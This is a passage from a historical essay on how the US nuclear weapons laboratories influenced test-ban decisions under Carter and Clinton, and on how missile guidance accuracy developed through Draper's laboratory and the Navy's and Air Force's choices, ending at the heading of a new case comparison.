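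Their main argument was about ageing. Parts of a nuclear weapon deteriorate over a decade or two, and in theory technicians can rebuild the weapon as it was. Batzel said that in practice something always changes. A material goes off the market, safety standards tighten, or somebody finds a cheaper way to make a component. Small changes had sometimes caused large and unexpected effects. While testing continued, the people who judged whether a change was harmless constantly compared their predictions with real explosions. Without that experience, Batzel thought, specialists would lose their competence and eventually become "unable to recognize that they are becoming incompetent".

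The article printed opposite DeWitt's in 1983 makes the same case. The scientists who vouched for old weapons also designed new ones, and tests regularly showed them that their calculations could be wrong. This is a serious argument, and similar reasoning would apply in any field where experts seldom see the results of their decisions. It was also convenient for the laboratories, because it made continuous work on new weapons a condition of looking after the old ones. DeWitt pointed out that, if the argument was correct, no president could ever sign a complete ban.

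In a letter to Representative Jack Kemp, Agnew conceded that with ample money, unrestricted materials and adequate non-nuclear testing, the laboratories could maintain the existing stockpile for at least ten years. He was more worried that the United States would lose its ability to design new weapons within a few years of a ban, while the Soviet Union could keep its designers in practice with small secret tests. He opposed further limits unless Moscow agreed to real cuts in its nuclear and conventional forces.

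Senator Claiborne Pell asked how much work the laboratories would lose. Agnew answered that weapons made up less than half of Los Alamos's work, and that between a fifth and a third of the weapons work was directly connected with tests. A ban would therefore have removed at most about a sixth of the laboratory's work, and Agnew suggested that closer inspection of the stockpile might replace it. Batzel wanted to keep 60 to 80 per cent of Livermore's effort if testing stopped. These answers make it harder to explain the directors' opposition by money alone. But Pell suspected that after some years without tests there would be little point in maintaining the rest of the weapons work either.

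Other experts from the same laboratories disagreed with them. In August 1978 three men wrote to Carter that inspection and repair could keep the existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests. They were Norris Bradbury, who had directed Los Alamos for 25 years, J. Carson Mark, who had led its theoretical division for 26, and Richard Garwin, a consultant there since 1950. They wrote that problems found by inspection had almost never required a nuclear test to solve, whereas Batzel had told Kemp that several had. Only people with access to the secret files could say how far these statements conflicted.

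Bradbury and Mark no longer ran anything that depended on testing, so their letter is close to the evidence Jamieson's theory requires, the opinion of equally expert people with less at stake. Their dissent suggests that a director's position shaped his advice to some extent. But the letter's three signers chose to speak out, so they are not a random sample of retired weapons designers.

DeWitt also made what amounts to a charge of lock-in. The laboratories had made American warheads so light and efficient that they left little margin for error, and their designers now doubted that anyone could rebuild them reliably without testing. Joseph Landauer, a Livermore official, observed in 1980 that Soviet weapons were generally heavier and possibly more dependable to manufacture. DeWitt asked why the government had let the laboratories produce designs that ruled out a treaty it had officially sought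 for twenty years. He answered that the laboratories had never had to take the prospect of a ban seriously. He also thought their scientists were clever enough to produce sturdier designs quickly if they had to.

### Did the directors turn Carter around?

Carter took office in January 1977 wanting a complete test ban, and American, British and Soviet negotiators began work on one that year. In the autumn the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, softened his demand that nuclear explosions for civil engineering remain legal. By the end of the year the three countries were discussing a treaty of indefinite duration.

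In *Harold Agnew Speaks Out*, a 1981 interview in Los Alamos Science, Agnew said that Energy Secretary James Schlesinger arranged for him and Batzel to see Carter, and that they talked for almost two hours. He said they "influenced Carter with facts" and that, as a result, the president did not introduce the treaty. He had no doubt that they had "turned Carter around", because they had made so many enemies on the other side. DeWitt dated the meeting to the summer of 1978 and accepted Agnew's claim, writing that progress toward a treaty stopped afterwards.

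The declassified documents are evidence against this form of the claim, partly because they show that opposition to a ban was older and broader. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defense secretary in March 1977, six weeks after the inauguration, that a ban was not in the country's interest. In April 1978 they said they wanted tests to correct faults, replace old weapons, fit existing warheads to new missiles, add safety features and make sure that weapons would survive an attack. They also doubted that the United States could detect Soviet cheating. The military was the laboratories' customer, and the Chiefs did not need the laboratories to point out these interests.

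The laboratories' opinion carried weight in the White House discussions of a test ban. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* records a meeting there in May 1978 at which every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed that it could support a treaty of fixed duration, which the British had proposed. General David Jones, speaking for the Chiefs, refused because of verification and because the laboratory directors believed they could not maintain adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing. Jones acknowledged that the directors had been considering a permanent ban, and the committee decided to ask them again about a temporary one.

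The same minutes contain an unusually direct reference to jobs. Defense Secretary Harold Brown argued that announcing a plan to resume testing when the treaty expired would make it easier to retain laboratory staff and win votes in Congress, and would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to extend the ban.

Carter settled on a five-year ban and ruled out tests at the kiloton level. In the State Department's June *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Schlesinger argued that without such tests, the laboratories' ability to retain their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five. Burr writes that Schlesinger, the laboratory directors and the Joint Chiefs complained that they had been left out of the five-year decision, and that their efforts succeeded. Carter wrote "ok" on a *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC* by Brzezinski, his national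 security adviser, that cut the term to three years. The draft permitted experiments with a yield of less than one hundred pounds of explosive. Under its terms, Carter would also tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing after the ban unless studies showed this to be unnecessary.

In July, Schlesinger (1978) reported the directors' reaction to the White House in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President’s Assistant*. He wrote that they clearly preferred three years because it would delay the loss of design skills, and that it would be hard to motivate good people to stay without visible proof that testing would resume. He put the chance that a critical weapon would develop a fault in the meantime at "some (low) probability". In private, staff morale took up at least as much of the argument as the danger of an unreliable weapon.

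By September 1978, Brown and Schlesinger were warning that the test ban might endanger Senate approval of SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. Schlesinger also predicted a confrontation with Congress, and Brzezinski wanted to prolong the talks. Burr reports that Carter nevertheless told Brzezinski he was inclined to go ahead with a three-year ban and to conclude it at the same time as SALT II. The Soviet negotiators were moving toward American positions on monitoring stations and inspections.

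In June 1979, shortly before signing SALT II, Carter handed Brezhnev a handwritten note of his aims for the next round of talks, according to a footnote to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1979). One aim was a comprehensive test ban, with or without Britain. The State Department's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* lists telegrams and White House meetings on the subject well into 1980, but the prospects for a ban had collapsed by then. Herbert York, who negotiated for Carter and had been Livermore's first director, later said that "all was lost" after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

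At the time, Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests*, an article about the administration's "cold feet", listed several causes: doubts about ratification, disagreement among scientists, vigorous lobbying by opponents, and a shift in the debate from whether the United States could verify a ban to whether its weapons would stay reliable. This shift increased the laboratories' influence because they were the leading authority on reliability.

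Agnew and Batzel probably did have an effect, though not the one Agnew thought. Their advice was one reason the proposed ban shrank from a permanent one to a three-year one with a declared intention to resume testing, but Carter still wanted a treaty. The delay may have mattered more than anything said in the meeting, since the treaty was nearly ready in the summer of 1978 and still unfinished when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan eighteen months later. Even without the delay, Brezhnev might have refused the final terms, or the Senate might have rejected the treaty.

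Late in Carter's term, his defense and energy secretaries supported a plan to increase nuclear tests from 10–12 a year to about 20, according to a memorandum published by the State Department. Ronald Reagan ended the test ban negotiations in July 1982.

### The X-ray laser

Reagan's arrival gave the laboratories a chance to promote a new weapon, the X-ray laser. A nuclear explosion in space would power beams of X-rays that would destroy Soviet missiles far above the atmosphere. According to press reports that DeWitt cited, Teller and his Livermore colleague Lowell Wood met Reagan in the summer of 1982 to promote the laser and related weapons, and asked for $200 million a year.

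DeWitt thought that, if it worked at all, it would take decades of expensive development. An enemy might defeat it cheaply by scattering pieces of metal that looked like missiles on radar. Testing it in space would probably violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. But he most feared its effect on the test ban. If Congress and the president accepted the idea, the laboratories would need to keep testing for many years to develop it, and nobody could sign a treaty in the meantime. He wanted outside scientists to examine such proposals before they became huge secret projects that would "attain their own momentum".

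The X-ray laser never became a weapon, and the programme ended in the early 1990s. Its promoters fit the account of hype in Tang's list of mechanisms fairly well. Teller had promised Eisenhower clean bombs within seven years and later offered Reagan a reliable defence against missiles, and both forecasts supported the demand for further tests. Yet the outcome counts against the stronger claim of institutional momentum. Access to a president could win support for research on a weapon that did not work, but it did not get it deployed. Experiments could reveal the failure, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for persisting. A device that worked but had harmful side effects would have been a harder test.

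### Paying the laboratories not to test

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, resumed them under pressure from his military, and announced another moratorium in October 1991. In 1992 Congress passed a law that suspended American tests for nine months and required them to end completely by 30 September 1996 if other countries had also stopped. Between the suspension and that date, the law allowed up to 15 tests to fix specific safety or reliability problems, and Britain could have three of them.

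In the spring of 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's new energy secretary, received a request to approve the legal maximum of 15 nuclear tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. O'Leary was a lawyer who had worked for an electric utility and knew little about nuclear weapons. She astonished her staff by saying that she needed to learn more first. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in these events, described them in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019).

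She called a meeting with the laboratory directors and their weapons chiefs, and invited outsiders, including von Hippel, who had already written a memo against testing. At his suggestion she also invited Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert. In 1982 Kidder had asked an advisory committee of the University of California, which managed both laboratories, to examine whether the stockpile needed tests. After some months the university refused to let the committee take up the question. Members of Congress later asked Batzel to make Kidder available for a study, which became Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*.

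The proposed tests did not fit the law well. A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The only new feature available was a chemical explosive less likely to go off in an accident, intended for the warheads on submarine missiles, and the navy had vetoed it because it added weight and size. The president had to certify that a reliability test was vital to national security, but the laboratories did not seem to have a specific doubt about any weapon. One of the officials who presented the list said it also included tests to fill gaps in basic physics and to study bombs that other countries might build.

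Two of the outsiders favoured testing on political grounds. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and longtime government adviser, believed that Clinton would need the directors' support to get a treaty through the Senate, and would have to allow the tests to win that support. Schlesinger, now an elder statesman, wanted to let Britain test and thought that the United States might as well test too.

O'Leary was clearly unconvinced. Von Hippel recalls that Al Narath, the director of Sandia, then said in effect that if she gave the laboratories as much money for not testing as she had been giving them for testing, they could see it her way. The secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still opposed her when she took her conclusion to the National Security Council. Clinton sided with O'Leary. In a radio address on 3 July he acknowledged that more tests could bring some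 improvements in safety and reliability, but said that they would do too much damage to the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

When von Hippel joined the White House staff that autumn, he found a National Security Council official enforcing a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, with instructions to give the laboratories great freedom in spending it. Each of the three laboratory directors named the new facilities he would need in order to support a treaty. The result was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which replaced explosions with computer simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection. Its most expensive project was Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion array of 192 lasers that compress pellets of hydrogen fuel. The facility did not reach its goal of getting more energy out of a pellet than the lasers put in until December 2022. Well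 before then, it had given Livermore a reason to exist when some in the administration considered the laboratory redundant.

Weapons spending fell after the end of the Cold War until 1995, when the programme started. By 2019 it was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80 per cent. Von Hippel attributes only part of this growth to the programme. He also blames poor management and perhaps the profit-seeking companies that had taken over the laboratories.

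The settlement suggests that people with a stake in a research programme may defend its budget and scientific work more firmly than any particular use of them. The directors had argued for decades that test explosions were indispensable, but they stopped insisting on them when the government offered other work for the same people. Another explanation is that the president and large majorities in both houses of Congress wanted a treaty, so the directors would probably have lost a fight and had reason to take the best terms available. Narath also had less to lose than the other directors, because Sandia did not design the part of the weapon that explodes.

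Their technical argument also had some substance, and the money paid for research that addressed it. The laboratories used faster computers to model explosions in much finer detail, and checked the models against experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. They also increased the margin for error in existing warheads by injecting more of the hydrogen gas that boosts the first stage. Von Hippel writes that by 2008 most of the weapons establishment believed it could maintain confidence in the tested designs indefinitely without further tests. Bradbury, Mark and Garwin had been right that this was possible, though it cost a great deal and relied partly on computers that did not exist in 1978.

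Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, had suggested something similar in June 1978, when he proposed a "vigorous Safeguards program" of computer simulation and better quality assurance. The Joint Chiefs had already objected that such an important decision should not depend on speculation about future technology. Fifteen years later the technology was better, but the balance of power had also changed. The law now required the laboratories to justify each test, whereas Brown's 1978 plan would have required supporters of a ban to justify continuing it. O'Leary also put independent experts in the same room as the laboratory directors, while Carter had not received the contrary letter from Bradbury and his colleagues until August 1978, after he had cut the proposed treaty to three years.

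This kind of compensation could raise responsiveness, in the sense used in the previous section's illustration, because people who will keep their jobs either way have less reason to dispute a finding against their technology. But the government also paid to preserve the laboratories' ability to design weapons and prepare tests, so it suspended one kind of experiment while leaving the group that supported it in place.

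The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and Clinton signed it on the first day. Drell's warning about the Senate proved partly right. When the treaty came to a vote in 1999, 48 senators supported it and 51 opposed it, leaving it well short of the two thirds it needed. Burr describes the laboratories' support as lukewarm at best. But von Hippel attributes the defeat largely to Senator Jon Kyl, who secretly collected commitments from fellow Republicans in advance, and to the majority leader, Trent Lott, who kept the debate too short for supporters to rally the public. Opponents also doubted that anyone could verify the treaty or that it would stop other countries from acquiring weapons. Fifty of the 54 Republicans voted against it. Warmer testimony from the directors could hardly have won the 19 or so additional votes the treaty needed.

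The United States continued to observe the ban without ratifying it. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the tests then planned would involve no nuclear explosions.

### Minutes and memories

Participants in such disputes have reasons to misjudge their own importance. Agnew was proud of having stopped a treaty he thought dangerous. DeWitt deplored the result, but he had his own reason to believe Agnew's claim, since it supported DeWitt's case against the laboratories. They may agree on the story only because it suits them both. Von Hippel wrote down Narath's offer from memory 26 years after he heard it, and gave only its gist. His account deserves more trust than Agnew's claim mainly because he later saw officials enforce a spending floor, and anyone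 can look up the budgets that followed.

Minutes written at the time avoid the distortions of memory, but they record the positions people were prepared to defend in front of colleagues. A director was unlikely to tell the president that he wanted tests to protect his payroll. He did not need to, because officials regarded keeping weapons designers as a national interest in itself, so Brown and Schlesinger could discuss staffing openly. A remark about morale could come from a man protecting his institution or from one protecting the nuclear deterrent, and many of these men probably saw no difference.

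The files also have important gaps. Censors have removed most of the test yields from the Joint Chiefs' papers. Burr found no available paper trail for the weeks when Carter shortened the proposed test ban from five years to three, which is when the directors' influence on his policy was probably greatest.

Comparing the episodes avoids some of these problems, because the laboratories' advice changed much less than the response to it. Eisenhower suspended tests despite Teller's objections, Carter weakened his treaty but kept pursuing it, and Clinton stopped testing altogether. In 1978 the directors had the Joint Chiefs, the energy secretary and many members of Congress on their side. In 1993 they still had the military leadership but had lost the energy secretary, the president and the majority in Congress. The laboratories' expertise and access got them a hearing every time, but their success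 depended heavily on who else wanted the same outcome.

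## Interviews with designers: how missiles became accurate

When the weapons laboratories resisted a test ban, the government had already been funding their experiments for years. The engineers who made missiles accurate began in a weaker position, because in the early 1950s few people had asked for what they could do. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie told their story in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), drawing on documents and on interviews with engineers, officers and officials, including the former defense secretary James Schlesinger. The book won the Fleck Prize from the Society for Social Studies of Science (Chaudhury, 2019, *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*).

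MacKenzie thought missiles became accurate mostly through the ordinary business of organisations. In a passage that Downes quotes in *Response 9*, MacKenzie wrote that the typical daily concern was "not Armageddon, or even the Russians, but getting the job done", along with winning the next contract and keeping rivals out of one's area of work. He rejected the simpler explanations that accurate missiles were bound to arrive because guidance naturally improves as engineers learn, or that generals and politicians decided they needed accuracy and ordered it.

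### How a missile finds its way

Inertial guidance works out a missile's position from its starting point and its motion, much as a passenger in a car with blacked-out windows could work out where it was by precisely feeling every turn and change of speed. Gyroscopes sense rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration. A computer adds up the acceleration over time to get the velocity, then adds up the velocity to get the position. The system needs no outside signal, so an enemy can't jam it, but small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *b*, then after a time *t* the calculated position is wrong by ½*bt*².

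A ballistic missile needs guidance only for the few minutes its engines are burning. After that the warhead falls freely, so where it lands depends almost entirely on its velocity at release. To travel 10,000 kilometres it must leave at about seven kilometres a second, and an error of one metre a second moves the point of impact by roughly six kilometres. Guidance also requires the exact launch position, which is harder to determine for a submarine than for a silo.

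Engineers measure accuracy by the *circular error probable*, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. If the misses follow a bell curve and scatter equally in all directions, the chance of landing within a distance *R* of the target is

1 − 0.5^*k*, where *k* = (*R*/CEP)².

Suppose a warhead will destroy an underground missile silo if it lands within 500 metres. With a CEP of five nautical miles, it has about one chance in 500 of destroying the silo. With a CEP of half a nautical mile, it has nearly one chance in five, and at 100 metres it is almost certain to succeed. A CEP of half a nautical mile is good enough for attacking a city. Increasing the explosive yield helps much less than improving accuracy, because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP therefore improves the chance of destroying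 the silo as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

Strategists call attacks on an enemy's weapons and other military targets *counterforce*. Critics feared accurate missiles because a country that could destroy its opponent's missiles in their silos might be tempted to strike first.

FORCE's *How one man's vision and determination led to unexpected breakthrough*, an extract from Thomas Wildenberg's history of Draper's laboratory, is the source of the figures below for Atlas. Miraglia's *Nuclear strategy and the development of military technology* is the source for Polaris. NTI's *Design Characteristics of United States Missiles* (2012) is the source for the other two.

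| Missile | CEP |
|---|---|
| Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile (specification from the 1950s) | 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) or better |
| Polaris A-3, launched from submarines (1964) | 0.5 miles (about 0.9 km) |
| Minuteman III, launched from silos | 100–200 m |
| Trident II, launched from submarines (1990) | 91 m |

The trend is real, but the individual figures are less certain than they look. The Navy originally put the CEP of Polaris A-3 at 1.2 miles. The lower figure came from flight tests in which its engineers calibrated the monitoring instruments more favourably, and Miraglia thinks the true value is hard to establish. Nobody has fired these missiles along their wartime routes, so estimates depend on tests elsewhere and on calculation. Loukissas (2006) writes in *Reading Response* that people used the remaining doubt to defend manned bombers, argue for larger warheads,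 and oppose the MX, a big land-based missile of the 1970s and 1980s, among other things.

MacKenzie found that the people who produced the accuracy figures doubted them because they knew how much judgement had gone into them. Opponents of the missiles also distrusted the figures, for their own reasons. The most confident were people committed to a programme but not directly involved in the measurements. This group would include many of the officials who decide whether a programme continues.

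### How Draper's laboratory found its customers

Charles Stark Draper taught aircraft instrumentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was a keen pilot who liked aerobatics. His laboratory, now an independent company called Draper, dates its founding to 1932 (Draper, 2019). During the Second World War it designed a successful gunsight, the Mark 14. In 1953 its engineers installed an inertial system called SPIRE in a B-29 bomber, and the system guided the plane from Massachusetts to California.

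At that time there was little demand for such a system in missiles. American engineers had studied long-range ballistic missiles since 1946, but according to Watson's *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department* (1998), the technology was lacking and the armed services had no clear requirement. Aircraft could already carry the atomic bomb. The hydrogen bomb made missiles more promising because it could be both light and extremely destructive, so a missile could miss by miles and still be useful.

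In 1953 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann began to review the Air Force's missile plans, working closely with Draper and other outside experts. It settled on an Atlas missile that would carry a one-megaton warhead 5,500 nautical miles with a CEP of five miles or better. Draper said he could foresee much better accuracy.

Draper also had to persuade a buyer. Convair, the company developing Atlas, planned to guide it with a ground-based system called Azusa. Its managers liked SPIRE's performance but not its bulk. Draper told them he could do the job with smaller components his laboratory was developing, and they gave him a study contract for an inertial system that might replace Azusa. The contract paid for a new guidance group. In early 1955 the Air Force took over as sponsor through the division that General Bernard Schriever had set up to run the Atlas programme.

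Schriever's guidance expert, Lieutenant Colonel Paul Blasingame, had taken his doctorate at MIT in 1950 and studied in a programme that Draper created for Navy and Air Force officers. Wildenberg thinks that Blasingame undoubtedly influenced the decision to sponsor Draper's laboratory. This need not mean favouritism, since an officer who understood inertial guidance in 1955 had probably learned it from Draper, but it does mean that the Air Force's technical judgement came largely from its own supplier.

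The contract created a similar difficulty. The Air Force asked the laboratory to investigate whether anyone could build an inertial system small and accurate enough for Atlas. It was therefore paying Draper, the best-known advocate of inertial guidance, to judge whether it would work. Jamieson's worry about officials who depend on researchers for information applies here, although Draper's optimism turned out to be justified.

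The research then made further work easier. Two of the laboratory's mathematicians, Richard Battin and Hal Laning, had to devise a method of steering because there was no literature to consult. In their first scheme, the missile stored a planned trajectory and corrected any departure from it. This was hard to do on the analogue computers of the day, but the laboratory now had people who had worked through the problem when few others had.

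Draper's engineers next turned to the Navy. According to Draper's *Navy Strategic Systems*, they have designed the guidance for every ballistic missile that the Navy has deployed on submarines. Draper himself was a consultant to the Navy's missile office in its early years. By 1964 nearly all the officers and officials who had led the office's work in 1957 had left, but Miraglia found Draper still listed among those attending its meetings. Staff have continued to move between the Navy and the company. In *Q&A with Steven J. DiTullio*, Burgess interviewed a former submarine officer who joined the company in 1984 and rose to run its strategic missile work.

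The laboratory did not create the first accuracy requirement that it met. The committee's five-mile standard reflected the power of the hydrogen bomb, and Draper told the people setting it that they could expect greater accuracy. The better evidence that laboratory work created requirements comes from the 1970s. By Miraglia's account, Schlesinger and Henry Kissinger wanted a new nuclear doctrine in 1973 that would take full advantage of the available technology. Multiple warheads on Air Force missiles had made small, selective attacks on military targets conceivable, and President Nixon approved a doctrine along those lines in January 1974. The doctrine then called for still greater accuracy. Twenty years after Draper made his promise, engineers had helped to make a strategy conceivable, though this does not show that they campaigned for it.

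### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Economists who study innovation often describe technologies as following "natural trajectories", such as computers getting faster and missiles getting more accurate. One of them, Giovanni Dosi, wrote that an established path shows "a momentum of its own". In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) accepted that such patterns have momentum but denied that it is ever their own. He cited Hughes's study of hydrogenation as evidence, and also argued that a pattern persists partly because the people involved believe it will.

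His clearest example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed that speeds would rise about tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie that he had therefore aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. A specialist advised him that new chips would be about four times as fast, so he used enough processors working in parallel to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. The finished machine would then count as further evidence for the trend.

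The shared forecast also restrained designers. A machine much faster than the trend would have cost more and been more likely to fail, so managers and financiers could use the expected rate of improvement to judge whether a proposal was too ambitious.

The prediction that missiles would become more accurate also discouraged people who opposed it. MacKenzie says these opponents feared that greater accuracy might make a first strike attractive, but often felt unable to resist it because they assumed that it was coming anyway and that no arms control agreement could stop it. Their silence made it easier for the improvements to go ahead.

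Unlike sunk cost or the self-interest of a research constituency, this mechanism can affect people who have no stake in the technology. MacKenzie acknowledges that it has limits, since many confident predictions fail and physical obstacles can prevent progress that everyone expects. He adds that early adoption attracts further research, so some technologies "may be best because they have triumphed". Belief is hard to separate from ordinary progress because both produce steady improvement. The most useful evidence comes from customers who could have bought the same improvements but wanted something else.

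### Customers with other priorities

Airlines were one such customer. An airliner crossing an ocean can tolerate an error of a few miles, because radio beacons help it find the airport. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie describes how civil buyers were satisfied with a drift of about one nautical mile per hour of flight and wanted reliability and lower cost more than further accuracy.

Their preferences helped a different kind of instrument succeed, the laser gyroscope, which detects rotation with light instead of a spinning rotor. A prototype worked in 1963, but engineers needed another twelve years to produce a practical one that passed its tests convincingly. MacKenzie thinks the most important event in its acceptance was Boeing's decision to use it in the 757 and 767 airliners. Although the armed forces had been heavily involved in the underlying science, he thinks the result may not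 reflect any specifically military need. Such a large part of the industry would probably not have turned away from extreme accuracy if guidance had been naturally progressing towards it.

The Navy is a better test, because it bought nuclear missiles from the same small group of engineers as the Air Force. Spinardi (1990) argues in *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II* that the Navy wanted Polaris to be accurate enough to hit Soviet cities but not accurate enough to attack protected military targets. Attacking those targets was the Air Force's mission, and admirals feared that competing for it would invite interference. Some naval officers wanted the Navy to match everything the Air Force could do, but for years they lost the argument.

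Funding strengthened the Navy's preference. Until 1962 its missile office maintained a small counterforce project in case national strategy changed. One of the project's ideas was a *star tracker*, a telescope that would sight a star during flight and correct the guidance system. But the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted submarines as a secure reserve that could threaten cities. According to Miraglia, he allowed the submarine programme seven budget extensions between 1960 and 1964 while denying the Air Force the money for a new counterforce bomber. The Navy gradually abandoned the counterforce research.

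The star tracker came back when Kearfott, a guidance company, tried to sell it to the Navy for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. Downes quotes one guidance expert from MacKenzie's book, who described his attitude to this kind of system as "I could provide it, so I should provide it." A superior disagreed. The Navy thought the device would add cost and complexity, and accepted it only under pressure from the Department of Defense.

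The proposal then became a public controversy. Members of Congress feared that the system would be so good at destroying Soviet missiles that it would upset the balance of deterrence, and the project ended in December 1969. Engineers had found no defect in the star tracker, but this fear persuaded the government not to deploy it, as a disqualifying technical finding would have. The supplier was committed to the project but could not save it without a customer who cared, and by Spinardi's account the Navy's leaders did not much mind losing it.

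The victory was temporary, because the next missile, Trident I, carried a star tracker. The device now served the Navy's main aim of staying hidden, since a submarine whose missiles could correct for its uncertain position could come near the surface less often to check where it was. Spinardi also reports that some officials saw Trident as a chance to pursue counterforce without attracting attention in Congress, by presenting it as an improvement in range and accuracy. Responsiveness thus depended partly on how the programme's supporters described what they were building.

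The Soviet Union offers a third comparison, though the evidence is thinner. Its engineers faced the same physics, but a country willing to build larger warheads could compensate for some inaccuracy. Downes notes that MacKenzie considered several reasons why Soviet guidance developed differently, including the possibility that the Soviet Union had different priorities from the United States. MacKenzie was speculating, and the contrast should be treated with caution. Between 1972 and 1980 the Soviet Union modernised its missiles with high accuracy, multiple warheads and large yields.

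### The case for strategy

Many defence specialists would explain the whole history more simply. American leaders came to prefer military targets, so they bought accurate missiles, which are useful against them. An NDU Press article (2025) reflects this view and contends that those leaders have understood since the mid-1970s that a deliberate threat against populations lacks credibility. On this account, Draper's laboratory merely supplied what the country needed.

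The history of Trident II gives this view considerable support. In 1973 Schlesinger began pressing the Navy for accuracy. The Navy's missiles often missed by more than they should have, and its engineers lacked the statistical models to explain why. After Schlesinger discussed the problem with Admiral Levering Smith, who ran the missile office, the Navy began an Improved Accuracy Program in 1974. It considered satellite navigation, warheads that homed in on their targets, and a better star tracker, and chose the star tracker because it already understood that technology. The missile office does not seem to have behaved like researchers eager to deploy their invention. Miraglia describes it as unenthusiastic and suspects that it deliberately overstated the programme's cost at $1.5 billion.

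The Soviet build-up added to the pressure. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a former senior official, warned that a Soviet attack might destroy nearly all the American missiles in silos, and claims of a 90 per cent loss spread widely. The Air Force responded with the MX, but nobody could agree on a safe place to put it. Submarines were much harder to find than missiles in silos. Spinardi concludes that the Navy adopted counterforce mainly because of these changes in the wider defence community, since interest inside the Navy remained limited throughout the 1970s.

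Strategy explains the earlier period less well. Draper promised accuracy well beyond the specification two decades before Schlesinger demanded it from the Navy. In 1962 McNamara said publicly that the main target in a nuclear war should be the enemy's forces, not its civilians, yet he was paying the Navy for missiles suited to cities. The same national strategy thus produced different technical demands on the two services. The United States was also responding partly to its own prediction of what the Soviet Union would achieve. Nitze had little intelligence on Soviet missiles and had to assume their accuracy, and Miraglia notes that his assessment of Soviet forces proved wrong after the Cold War.

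Miraglia goes further and argues that politicians had only superficial control over Trident II. Its designers gave it a third stage for extra range, which meant at least two fewer warheads per missile, or 48 fewer on a submarine with 24 missiles. They also did little about communications, so a commander would have needed hours to assign new targets during a war. These are good reasons to think the designers still put the submarine's survival first. But the executive branch had asked for a missile accurate enough to destroy silos and got one, so its control was more than superficial.

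Research spending may still have made the purchase harder to refuse. In 1985 the Federation of American Scientists complained that Trident II had moved easily through Congress. It argued that members were reluctant to deny money for research and development, which they wrongly regarded as harmless, and that by the time they had to vote on buying a weapon, its constituencies had made the purchase "inevitable". The prediction was correct, and the Navy deployed the missile in 1990. However, many members who opposed the MX supported Trident II as an alternative. Naval Gazing (2023) also lists the nuclear laboratories' desire for more work among the reasons the missile received a new and larger warhead. There were so many motives for supporting the missile that one cannot tell from the vote how much the earlier spending mattered. Development money did not guarantee deployment, since the Poseidon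 star tracker had also received it and was dropped.

### Learning from one history

Loukissas admired *Inventing Accuracy* but complained that MacKenzie removes barriers to intervention without showing how to intervene. If accuracy is a product of human choices, readers want to know whose choices to change and how. The complaint is fair in that MacKenzie offers no general method, but the history he covers does include some examples of intervention. Congress stopped the Poseidon star tracker after the debate became public, and Schlesinger changed the Navy's course by asking for something different and finding money for it. In both cases, people outside the programme treated accuracy as a political decision rather than leaving it to the engineers.

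A detailed history can establish that a mechanism exists. Draper obtained money by making a promise, trained an officer who later advised his sponsor, and kept his place as the officials around him changed. A statistical comparison of missile budgets would miss most of those steps. The Air Force and the Navy had access to the same techniques but made different choices, which is strong evidence against the idea that technical possibility alone determines what governments deploy.

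Interviews need checking against records even when the witnesses are honest. Miraglia found that most former leaders of the Navy's missile office believed it had always concentrated on surviving an attack and retaliating against cities, but their organisation's minutes show that it had once studied counterforce weapons. The people who knew about that work had left, and their successors assumed the remaining policy was the original one.

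It is also hard to say what would have happened without Draper, because his laboratory had competitors. *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* compares two guidance systems for the missile, one from General Electric that relied partly on radio and an all-inertial one from Arma. The Air Force might have obtained accurate missiles from other firms, perhaps some years later. MacKenzie's evidence is much stronger on how Draper's group gained its position than on how much the group affected the final result.

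One case also cannot show how often researchers succeed in creating demand. MacKenzie chose guidance because it became extremely accurate, and few books are written about inventions that users rejected. For example, engineers in the Navy's programme also designed a small transmitter for the nose of Polaris, which would have signalled to the submarine whether its missile had flown properly. Submariners disliked it because they would have had to stay near the surface to receive the signal, and the Navy abandoned it in 1968.

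## Case comparison: large programmes carried through and large programmes cancelled

To judge how often money and commitment carry a large programme through, one must compare successes, such as missile guidance, with failures. The United States used the atomic bomb in 1945, and Britain and France put the supersonic airliner Concorde into service in 1976. By contrast, President Kennedy cancelled a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961, and Congress stopped an American supersonic airliner in 1971. The relevant questions for each programme are how much the government had spent, who depended on the work, what research had shown, and what decided the outcome.

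### The atomic bomb

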